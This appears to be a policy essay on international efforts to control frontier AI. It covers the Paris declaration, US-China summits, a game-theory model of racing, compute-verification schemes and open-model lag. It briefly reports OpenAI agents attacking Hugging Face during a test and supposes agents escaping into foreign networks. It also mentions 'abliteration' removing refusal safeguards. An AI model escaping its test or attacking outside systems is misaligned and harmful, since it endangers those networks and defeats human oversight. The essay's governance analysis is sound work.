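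None of this is binding. Only a law can make testing mandatory, and the leaders did not promise to pass one. The proposed institution could call a meeting about a dangerous model but would have no stated power to stop the model. Testing before deployment would also come too late to prevent an accident like the attack on Hugging Face.

At publication on 21 September, the list had 22 names, two of them Finnish, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed through their foreign ministers. The first signatories extended beyond the usual European circle to include Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Singapore. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. The President of the Republic of Finland encouraged others to join.

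However, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing on 22 September, along with the United States and China. France's absence was odd enough to make the headline of Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, because Emmanuel Macron was pressing for stronger controls at the UN that same week. Leaders who agree on the danger can still prefer their own initiative to someone else's.

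Norwegian academics criticized the appeal. Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI, told the broadcaster NRK that a signature from Støre does not control what an American company researches or develops. In *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026), the law professor Malcolm Langford called the appeal a promise to want to make rules, with no treaty, obligation or possibility of sanctions behind it. That is a fair reading of its legal force. Goodwin conceded that such appeals might help in the long run, but he thought the race was happening now and that Europe should also do more to build its own AI.

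### The Security Council and a UN convention

France convened a meeting of the UN Security Council on AI on 23 September. The chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face addressed it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI told the council, "We could lose control of the future to AI." AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing.

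This was useful support for a coalition of middle powers, because a prime minister who asks for independent testing can now point out that the companies have asked for it too. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, made roughly that argument to the Security Council when he said the companies were admitting that preventing disaster could not be left to them. But the council is a poor place for a coalition to make rules, because the United States and China can each veto a resolution. The American representative opposed any new global governance structure. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned countries against forming a technological clique and urged them to promote open-source models, which would make some of the proposed controls harder to apply.

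Singapore, which had signed the September call, soon suggested a more formal route when its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked whether the world needed a UN convention on AI like those on the law of the sea and climate change. IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026) quotes him calling loss of control "a very real risk" and reports that he dismissed anyone who claimed absolute control of a kill switch. He compared AI to a fast car, which needs brakes and seat belts because its engine is powerful, but he did not want to halt AI or slow it in general.

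His examples show how slow a convention can be. Governments spent nine years negotiating the law of the sea convention, finishing in 1982, and it came into force twelve years later. The United States still has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. A similar outcome for AI, with Washington following most of the rules without joining, might count as a success if it came quickly enough.

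### The Paris declaration

Macron held his own meeting on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people took part, many by video. Developers signed as well as governments, which was the main difference from September.

On the day of the declaration, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, had also signed, as had four civil society and research organisations. The list stayed open, and by 10 November Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom added. The wording was not fully settled either. The Élysée and Dutch government versions include verification among the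 matters that need immediate results, but the Canadian version omits it.

| Subject | What the signatories promised | Who would check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | To build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results in a shared public repository | National authorities and independent evaluators |
| Safety standards | To comply strictly with standards that national authorities set or recognise, throughout a model's life | The same authorities, with independent evaluators |
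| Shutdown | Developers will install ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use | Nobody named for this promise |
| Incidents | To share information and develop early warning, and to explore whether a new mechanism would help | Existing reporting bodies |
| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer confidential channels without fear of legal or professional retaliation | Each government |
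| Large-scale damage | Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is accountable, including across borders | National lawmakers and courts |

The shutdown promise is the most valuable one because it applies before release. It could have covered the test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, one of the companies that signed. But it cannot apply to open-weight models once people have downloaded them. For those models, developers only acknowledged the risk from people who remove safeguards. The text mentions "abliteration", a technique that removes a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

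Checking whether developers comply is the weak point. The obvious national authority to oversee OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft is American, but the US government did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions. A Canadian or French regulator has no right to inspect a laboratory in San Francisco. Developers also agreed to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practice, so a company could refuse a test it considered excessive without clearly breaking its word.

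China, Google and Meta did not sign either (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The signatories agreed to no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked teeth. A shared limit would have been much harder to negotiate because it would commit a developer to stop at a point its competitors might pass.

### Burnham and the G20

British and Norwegian ministers followed up quickly, agreeing on 12 November to share knowledge about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI and to cooperate more closely on testing. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also covers compute, defence and industrial policy, and expressly creates no legal rights or obligations. It is still the kind of arrangement a coalition needs, because it gives Norway access to the experience of one of the world's strongest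 public testing institutes.

Burnham wants to go further when Britain leads the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. He told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that he would seek an agreement, or "compact", on AI. His principles include human control, transparency, independent verification of AI development and making the most of AI's benefits. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) describes his evidence, mostly from the AI Security Institute. The institute wrote that AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months". It was highly uncertain, but believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

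The G20 includes both the United States and China, so Burnham's plan would test whether the two countries can be persuaded to take part. But the group usually works by consensus, so either could block strong language, and G20 communiqués are not binding. Burnham also acknowledged that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. Frontier developers will probably release several generations of models by then.

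A separate British effort brought in Google and Nvidia, which Macron had missed. They joined Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft in signing the ten Dumfries House Principles, named after the Scottish house where King Charles III had invited developers and others to meet. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that holds conferences on international affairs, drafted the principles. LaCasse reported the agreement, which took about two months to negotiate, on 4 December in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. This is an odd result for a theory about national leaders, because a constitutional monarch with no power over AI policy helped to secure two of the most important missing signatures. It also suggests that a company's willingness to sign is little evidence of whether a government could hold it to any commitment.

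### What the landmine treaty did without the great powers

The best precedent for going ahead without the great powers is the 1997 convention that bans anti-personnel landmines. Earlier talks had produced restrictions but no ban, partly because they required consensus. In October 1996 Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, surprised other governments by inviting them to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. Norway hosted the final negotiations under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and stayed out when it could not get them. Russia and China stayed out too.

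In December 1997, 14 months after Axworthy's invitation, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty. Fourteen months after the September 2026 call would be November 2027, when Burnham is due to host the G20 summit.

The treaty seems to have changed the behavior of some countries that never joined. Legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost disappeared, and most of the 50 or so countries that had once made them stopped. The United States never joined, but in 2014 Barack Obama ruled out using the mines outside the Korean peninsula. The treaty's influence is hard to separate from other causes, since the United States had already stopped exporting the mines in 1992 and had other weapons that could do the same job. Still, stigma probably made it harder for a president to defend using mines.

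That restraint proved fragile. Donald Trump lifted Obama's limits in 2020. Joe Biden restored them in 2022, then approved anti-personnel mines for Ukraine in 2024. Russia has laid such mines in Ukraine on a huge scale. Finland, Estonia and Latvia, which all signed the September call, withdrew from the landmine treaty in the winter of 2025–26 because they feared Russia. A country that abandons a landmine ban when its neighbour becomes threatening might well abandon limits on AI too.

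The larger difficulty is that a ban on superintelligence, unlike a ban on landmines, does little good unless the countries likely to build it join. A country that stops using and selling landmines prevents injuries whatever Russia does, and many of the countries that signed the 1997 treaty, such as Italy, had been important producers. Norway and Kenya would prevent very little by promising not to build superintelligence, because neither was about to build it. A single developer outside the coalition could still cause a catastrophe in its member countries.

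Military planners could also tolerate replacing landmines with other weapons. The US and Chinese governments expect AI to be a source of economic and military strength for decades, so they would need a much better reason to give it up. Campaigners against landmines could introduce diplomats to people who had lost their legs. Loss of control of AI has produced worrying incidents, but most of the harm people fear has not happened, and a campaign that waits for comparable victims may be too late.

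A coalition on AI would have one advantage that the opponents of landmines lacked, because AI developers rely more on other countries than mine makers do. Frontier developers want foreign customers and depend on supplies from countries such as the Netherlands and Japan, whereas a simple mine takes few foreign parts to make. Leicht agrees that countries in the semiconductor supply chain have real leverage. He thinks using it to halt AI would be economically suicidal, but that they might do so anyway if the next few years went badly enough for them.

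### Standards before enforcement

Campaigners at the Future of Life Institute welcomed the diplomacy but wanted governments to use powers they already had. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, called on every country to license AI companies, make them liable for harm, bar them from its market if they failed basic safety requirements, and hold their executives criminally liable for significant harm. A parliament can pass such laws without waiting for the UN, even if enforcing them against a foreign company is difficult. So it is reasonable to ask leaders who sign a call for mandatory testing when their own countries will introduce a bill to require it.

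Defenders of the slower approach can answer that governments do not yet know how to enforce such rules well. A law against dangerous capabilities needs a test that detects them, and regulators in twenty countries need to agree on what the result means. If each country designs its own test, a company can promote its most flattering score. Somebody would also have to define a capability threshold before an international body could convene states when it is reached. On this view, the shared repository and the exchanges between testing institutes are preparation for enforcement, even though nobody has agreed to enforcement.

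The ozone agreements offer some support for that. In 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to little more than research and cooperation. Two years later, in Montreal, they agreed to binding cuts in the chemicals that destroy ozone. But the unenforced agreement became a strong one because the United States, the country that mattered most, wanted it to. The United States was a major producer of the chemicals and helped lead both negotiations, and its companies had begun to see a market for substitutes.

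A more convincing task for middle powers is to develop ways to verify a future deal between rivals. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, urges countries to invest in hardware that could verify an agreement involving both the United States and China. A country without a frontier developer can do this work and might be a more acceptable inspector than either rival. The hardware would still be useful if today's leaders in Washington and Beijing refused to cooperate but their successors changed course. Brakel also wants governments to act before the technology is ready, by pressing companies to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, until researchers have made it safe.

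The main argument against putting standards first is that they may take too long. If the British institute is right that self-improvement has come much closer, governments could finish an excellent testing framework too late for it to help. The September call and the Paris declaration clearly helped set the agenda, and they secured public promises from companies, but it is much harder to identify a training run or a release that either one changed.

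Leicht thinks middle powers should put their effort elsewhere. He argues that American politicians resent attempts to regulate their companies from abroad, and that these attempts make AI safety look like a European import. He would have middle powers protect themselves against AI-enabled crime and terrorism, prepare for economic disruption and build enough strength that others will listen to them later. Better defences would help against a cyberattack or an engineered pathogen whichever country's model made it possible. They would do less against a superintelligence that nobody could control, so a leader who follows Leicht's advice would still need another way to address that danger.

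The leaders who started these efforts do not claim they can finish them alone. Støre accepts that international control requires the United States and China. Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, said on 20 September that middle powers had an important role in reducing the risks. But Business Standard's *Australian PM Albanese urges world to act for humanity in AI race* (2026) reports that he also called Washington and Beijing "the big two giants" and asked them to cooperate. Balakrishnan was glad that Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed AI that month, but he acknowledged concerns that the guardrails emerging from their talks were thin.

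## The case that Washington and Beijing must act together

American companies build the most capable closed models and Chinese companies build the best open-weight ones, so Washington and Beijing have legal authority over almost everyone who could soon build something more dangerous. The two countries also have most of the hardware. Among the AI supercomputers that Epoch AI could identify in early 2025, the United States had about three quarters of the computing power and China about 15%. Most frontier development would therefore stop if these two countries agreed to stop it, whereas they could carry on much as before if only the other countries agreed.

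Some people think a deal between the American and Chinese leaders is necessary, and perhaps enough to start with, because they doubt that either will act alone when each can cite the other country as a reason not to. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, announcing a precautionary slowdown in September, warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a "significant national security risk". A Chinese official could make the same argument with more reason, since American companies are already ahead.

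### A race between two players

A simple model from game theory shows when restraint makes sense. Suppose each leader can either restrain their own country's developers or let them race. The table gives the value of each outcome to one leader, on an arbitrary scale where higher is better. The same table applies to the other leader.

| This leader's choice | The other side restrains | The other side races |
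| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 or 4 | 1 |

If both countries show restraint, each leader gets a payoff of 3, because AI develops more safely and neither country falls behind. If both race, each leader gets only 1, because both countries risk catastrophe and neither gains much of an advantage. A leader who shows restraint alone gets 0, because that leader loses the race and the danger remains. The most important factor is how much a leader would gain by racing alone.

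Suppose a leader values mutual restraint at 3, racing alone at 2, mutual racing at 1 and restraining alone at 0. If the leader believes the other side will restrain with probability *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 3*p* ≥ 1 + *p*, or when *p* is at least 50%. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the others. Mutual restraint is stable in this game, but so is mutual racing, because a leader who expects the other to race does better by racing too.

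If racing alone is worth 4, the average value of racing becomes 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. That is always 1 more than the value of restraint, however likely the other side is to hold back. In this situation, known as the prisoner's dilemma, both leaders race and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Trust doesn't help, because a leader who was certain the other would hold back would still gain by racing.

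The confidence a leader needs rises steeply between these two cases. If racing alone is worth *T*, and *T* is less than 3, restraint makes sense when *p* is at least 1/(4 − *T*), which is 67% when *T* is 2.5 and 91% when *T* is 2.9.

The value of racing alone depends largely on how dangerous the leader thinks AI is. Say that winning the race is worth 5 if the winner can control the result, and 0 if it ends in catastrophe. A leader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% values racing alone at 4 and faces a prisoner's dilemma. A leader who puts it at 60% values racing alone at 2 and faces a stag hunt. The two leaders could have identical laboratories, chips and armies. (A fuller model would also lower the value of mutual racing as the danger rose, which would make restraint easier still.)

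Convincing only one leader that AI could kill everyone would not be enough, though. A leader who values racing alone at 4 will race whatever the other does. The other, seeing this, will race too, because racing is then worth 1 and holding back is worth 0.

Real leaders also get to decide more than once. Even when racing alone is worth 4, restraint can last if each leader would respond to a breach by racing from then on. A leader who cheats gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in every later one, so cheating brings no net gain on average as long as the chance of another round is at least one in three. But this works only if the other side notices the breach quickly and the breach does not decide the contest. The threat of racing in later rounds would not deter a leader who thinks a few months' lead in superintelligence would be permanent.

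### What Trump has said

Donald Trump usually talks as though he were in the prisoner's dilemma. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in Ireland in September, according to ABC News. After Amodei asked companies to slow down, Trump wrote that the existential threat was a "hoax" and that the only safeguard AI needed was a president with a high IQ.

Trump set out his position most fully at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) reports that he said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He refused to stifle something that would be "bigger than the industrial revolution" and argued that whoever mastered it first would win. He also said the people warning about AI were the same ones who had predicted that global warming would kill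 everyone within 12 years.

Kovac notes that Trump was wrong to call climate change a hoax. The comparison is also weak because many of the people now warning about AI are building it, and they lose money if governments slow it down.

Trump called AI "actually amazing, but we have to be careful", and Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he promised to watch it closely through the Department of Justice. The department can investigate and prosecute companies that break existing law, which might deter some recklessness. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts that in his "hoax" post Trump had already claimed great "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies and singled out Amodei by name. But prosecutors usually act after somebody has done harm, and American prosecutors can do little about a laboratory in Hangzhou.

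A supporter could defend Trump's position without mentioning the climate. The United States is ahead in AI, and an international agency would find it easier to inspect American companies, which work under a free press and independent courts, than Chinese ones. If China cheated on a treaty, the United States might lose its lead without anyone becoming safer. This argument is reasonable for someone who thinks the danger is small, but it is much less convincing if the danger is large, because an American company could also lose control of its AI.

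### What Xi has said, and why Washington doubts it

In public, Xi Jinping has sounded more like a player in the stag hunt. At the White House on 24 September he said the two countries had the ability and responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control" (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). In Shenzhen in November he asked for closer coordination against AI's security risks and repeated the point about human control. China has also wanted a larger role in writing the rules, and in July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.

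Xi may well mean it. The Communist Party supervises China's newspapers, courts and large companies, so it has its own reasons to fear a technology it could not supervise.

American officials have several reasons for doubt. Chinese developers trail American ones, so a general slowdown would set them back less and might let them catch up. China also wants the United States to relax its export controls on chips, and safety talks are a polite way to raise the subject. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). The phrase "human control" is also loose enough to cover an officer in Beijing ordering an AI system to attack a power grid.

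None of this shows that Xi is insincere. A leader who wants both countries to hold back would give much the same speech as one who wants only the other country to. Asking for a major concession, such as letting foreign inspectors into a data centre or cancelling the release of a strong open-weight model, is the way to tell them apart. It would be fair to test Washington the same way. Scott Bessent, Trump's Treasury secretary, says American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, so a Chinese official could reasonably see an American safety proposal as a plan to preserve that lead.

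### The Washington summit

A week before Xi's state visit of 23 to 25 September, Bessent said he was willing to discuss the AI risks that both countries faced (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). On the 24th, Trump lowered expectations, writing that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claiming that China felt the same way (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*).

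The two governments nevertheless agreed to two modest steps. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists them together as item seven. One is an "AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The other is a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the American wording beside the Chinese. The two are nearly identical, except that the American version calls the technology "Super Intelligence" and promises the next exchange "by" November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, though the Chinese list says "AI" throughout.

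Neither passage limits what developers may train or requires anyone to test a model. Neither defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one or specifies what happens after a breach. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But Wang Zichen, of the Beijing-based Center for China and Globalization, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms as an effort to keep the relationship stable for longer, though he thought the leaders' personal diplomacy mattered too.

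A precedent for the incident channel is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the previous year, messages between the leaders sometimes took hours to arrive. The hotline did not reduce either country's nuclear arsenal, but Lyndon Johnson and Alexei Kosygin used it during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war to explain what their fleets were doing.

An AI channel could do something similar. If agents escaped from an American company's test and broke into Chinese networks, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Washington could call Beijing to say it was an accident, not an attack. It could also pass on technical details in time for Chinese engineers to block the intrusion. This would make a war over a misunderstanding less likely and might limit the damage from a real loss of control. The channel would not stop a company from building the agents.

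### From Washington to Shenzhen

On 28 September China called its dialogue with the US an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). The next day Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, because it would hurt American companies (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

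Bessent was more encouraging in a New York speech on 10 November, described in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, but warned against any "illusions about the differences" between them. Six days later the Commerce Department again tightened controls on advanced chips, this time including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

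Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC they both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". They had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The same day, Trump repeated his opposition to strong AI regulation and said he would not allow it.

Bessent described a more specific result the next day. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes him as saying that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". These are different rules, because a missile-defence system that fires by itself at an incoming missile would break the first but perhaps not the second. The Chinese account of the meeting,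 *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), includes Xi's general appeal for human control but no military agreement.

A clear rule on military decisions would be worth having, and it would build on Joe Biden and Xi's agreement in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But such a rule would restrict only what the armed forces did with AI models, leaving developers free to build more capable ones.

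The model may explain why the leaders have made progress on hotlines and military decisions first. Neither country gains much by being the only one without a hotline, or the only one whose weapons might start a war by mistake, so they lose little through restraint. Bessent made the same point when he said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". Slowing the development of frontier models would directly affect competition, and the two leaders have agreed on very little about it. They are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

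### What a binding deal would need

The two leaders would first have to agree on a limit precise enough that both sides could tell when someone had crossed it. MIRI's model treaty, for example, would ban training runs that use more than a trillion trillion (10²⁴) arithmetic operations, far less than today's leading models need. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, probably took about 20 times that many. The treaty would also require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

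The second number is so small because large clusters can reach the limit quickly. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40% of that in a long training run. At that rate, 16 chips would take about five years to reach the limit. A thousand chips would take a month, and 100,000 chips, the size of a large modern cluster, would take about seven hours. Inspectors who visited a big data centre even once a week could easily miss a violation.

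A limit on computation would also need regular revision, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation. A limit on capabilities would address the danger more directly, but both governments would have to trust the same tests, and they have only just begun to discuss exchanging testing methods.

#### Checking chips and data centres

Verification would probably begin with chips, because only a few factories can make advanced ones. Each side could declare its stock, and inspectors could compare the declaration with factory records and what they found in data centres. Satellites and electricity records would help them find large sites, which can draw as much power as a small city. A cluster of 16 chips draws about 20 kilowatts and would fit in a room, so inspectors would have to rely on chip records and informants to find hidden clusters of that size.

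The inspectors would also need to know what the declared chips were doing. Chips training a large model usually exchange data constantly and at high speed, while chips answering users' questions exchange much less. Monitoring equipment on the cables between the chips could detect that difference without copying the data. For a closer check, inspectors could ask an operator to repeat a small part of a declared computation, then check that the results matched. Engineers would still have to make the monitoring equipment hard to tamper with, and each government would have to believe that the other had not hidden a spying device in it.

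Secrecy is a serious obstacle. A data centre that trains models may also handle military work, customers' data and weights worth billions of dollars, so neither country would want the other's engineers near it. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which a count covering only American and Chinese territory would miss.

#### Responding to a breach

In the two-player model, a penalty lowers the value of racing alone. If that value starts at 4, a guaranteed penalty of 2 reduces it to 2, which turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If inspectors catch only half of all breaches, the penalty must be 4 to have the same effect. Better verification therefore allows milder penalties, which countries are more likely to carry out.

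The simplest response to a breach is for the other side to resume its own development. The countries could also use tariffs or cut off supplies, although Bessent says that China has placed few orders even for the American chips it is still allowed to buy, which makes a chip embargo less of a threat. All of these responses need time to work. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was designed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that others could react if it started to build one. An AI deal would need a similar margin, with the limit set well below the level at which a model becomes uncontrollable. Nobody knows where that level is, which is a good reason to leave a wide margin.

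#### Being able to stop

A leader who promises to halt AI development must be able to do it. Officials would need an up-to-date list of large data centres, the legal power to shut down a training run and technical staff who could check that it had stopped. They would also need to know which hospitals, banks and power companies depended on the same computers, and to practise the shutdown as they do their responses to floods and epidemics.

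Neither country could probably do this today. A US president might have to rely on the 1934 emergency power, which a court might not extend to data centres. Xi faces fewer legal obstacles, but a provincial official who has spent years attracting a data centre may be reluctant to report everything that happens inside it.

Each government could develop this capacity without waiting for the other. It would be useful in a domestic emergency, and it would add credibility to an offer to stop if the other side did. It would also let the governments use the new incident channel for more than explanation, since a warning that a model has escaped is much more useful to a government that can shut down the machines running it. The main drawback is that a switch for turning off a country's AI would tempt hackers, as well as any leader who wanted to hurt a company or silence a critic.

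A formal treaty would take even longer because two thirds of the US Senate would have to approve it. The leaders could first make a political commitment and start inspections under it, but a later president could abandon that commitment as easily as Trump could sign it.

### Countries and models outside the deal

The governments behind the September call and the Paris declaration would have little say in an agreement between Trump and Xi, although an AI catastrophe would affect their citizens too. They might also suspect the two powers of using safety as an excuse to protect their lead. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began similarly. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts that would let the five countries with nuclear weapons keep them. Other governments complained and won promises of access to civilian nuclear technology and of negotiations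 on disarmament, and almost every country eventually joined.

That treaty suggests that two rivals can start an agreement that the rest of the world later accepts, provided they offer something in return. For AI, this might mean access to chips and to models that have passed safety tests. The treaty's enforcement record is less reassuring. France and China did not join until 1992. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea joined, withdrew and tested a bomb. The world has survived those exceptions, but it might not survive even one uncontrolled superintelligence.

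Washington and Beijing together could put more pressure on a third country than either could alone. A government that cannot buy American chips can now try Chinese suppliers, and a developer that dislikes one country's rules can look to move to a country friendly with the other. If both demanded the same limits from their customers, it would be much harder to avoid those limits by switching from one to the other. Most countries would need many years to build a frontier model without chips or components from either.

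Open-weight models are a harder problem. A deal could stop future releases, since Chinese companies publish the best open models and Beijing could order them to stop. That would be a sacrifice for China, which promotes open models abroad, so Washington would probably have to offer something valuable in exchange. For example, it could permit more chip sales to data centres that accept inspection.

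No agreement could recall the models that people have already downloaded, and the best of these are only months behind the frontier. A cap on training signed by the two leaders would prevent people from getting much stronger models, at least from American or Chinese companies, but anyone with suitable hardware could still run and misuse the models they already have.

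## The case that no national leader can reach foreign research

Sceptics of national leadership argue that AI research crosses borders easily. If a US president halted all frontier development at home, researchers could take jobs abroad, and companies could move projects to foreign subsidiaries. Chinese developers would carry on, using methods that American laboratories had already published and models that anyone could download. Diplomats might eventually create an institution able to stop everyone else, but by then somebody might have built the system that the halt was supposed to prevent. The United States would have given up frontier development without making the world much safer.

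### Four ways around a halt

People who favour a halt worry about work moving abroad too. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda for a global moratorium, points out that many American frontier companies already use foreign subsidiaries and contractors to get around regulations and taxes. It asks whether these arrangements would make it harder for the US government to shut down dangerous development. Climate economists have a similar worry about carbon leakage, in which a factory closes under a strict carbon tax and reopens in a country without one. A research team can move more easily than a factory, but it still needs a large data centre.

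The claim that rivals would continue has the widest support. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a company or country that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. According to an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*), Mike Johnson, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September that the United States would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium. Even Dario Amodei, who asked the industry to slow down that month, thinks the need to stay ahead of China limits how much democracies can slow down.

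The political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in GZERO Media that AI models, once released, "can and will be everywhere", because software is much cheaper to copy or steal than physical goods. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a recent test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. A halt to future training would not withdraw the model.

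Finally, institutions may take too long to build. *Every Country Is on Its Own on AI* (2023), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, called it "likely a pipe dream" to create a body like those for nuclear arms control quickly enough to keep up with AI. Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and its statute came into force in July 1957, twelve years after the first bomb. Amodei has not given up on governments, but he calls the policy apparatus "slow and rickety" and worries that its early actions are at least a year behind the technology.

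### How long a halt would delay the danger

The argument is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose the leading country would reach some dangerous capability in *T* months if it kept going, and its rivals are *g* months behind. At their old speed, the rivals would need *T* + *g* months to get there. If they continue at a fraction *v* of that speed after the leader stops, they need (*T* + *g*)/*v* months. The halt therefore delays the capability by:

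(*T* + *g*)/*v* − *T*

Suppose the capability is 24 months away and rivals trail by three months. If they keep up their old pace, *v* is 1 and the delay is 27 − 24, or three months. If they slow to half that pace, they need 54 months and the delay is 30 months. The table shows how the delay changes with the rivals' pace and the lead, with the capability still 24 months away.

| Follower pace (*v*) | Delay with a 3-month lead | Delay with a 7-month lead |
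| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.25 | −2.4 months | 0.8 months |
| 1 | 3 months | 7 months |
| 0.75 | 12 months | 17 months |
| 0.5 | 30 months | 38 months |
| 0.25 | 84 months | 100 months |

The rivals' pace affects the delay much more than the size of the lead does. When rivals run at half speed, lengthening the lead from three months to seven adds eight months of delay. Slowing rivals from full speed to half speed adds at least 27 months. If they continue at full speed, the delay equals the lead, however far away the danger is.

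If researchers and investors left the United States to join its rivals, those rivals might advance faster than before, which would put the follower pace above 1. With a three-month U.S. lead, any pace above 1.125 would bring the capability sooner than if the United States had never stopped. This worst case for a halt would require a very large migration.

The formula assumes that the halt is complete and permanent and that rivals keep a steady pace. A temporary halt can delay the leader's arrival by no more than the length of the halt, so a six-month pause gains at most six months, even if every rival nearly stops.

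### How far behind the rivals are

Researchers have measured the lead fairly often. For each open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the day when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index of test results. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so the measured lag depends partly on the date chosen.

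How far open models lag behind closed ones also depends on the test. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed frontier on cybersecurity in October. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag of an earlier version, GLM-5.2, at four to seven months, down from six to ten for previous open models. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions but eight to ten on those with private questions. Developers may have tuned their models to the public questions, which would make the smaller gap a less reliable measure of general ability.

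These figures compare open models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States. Epoch AI compared the two countries and found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

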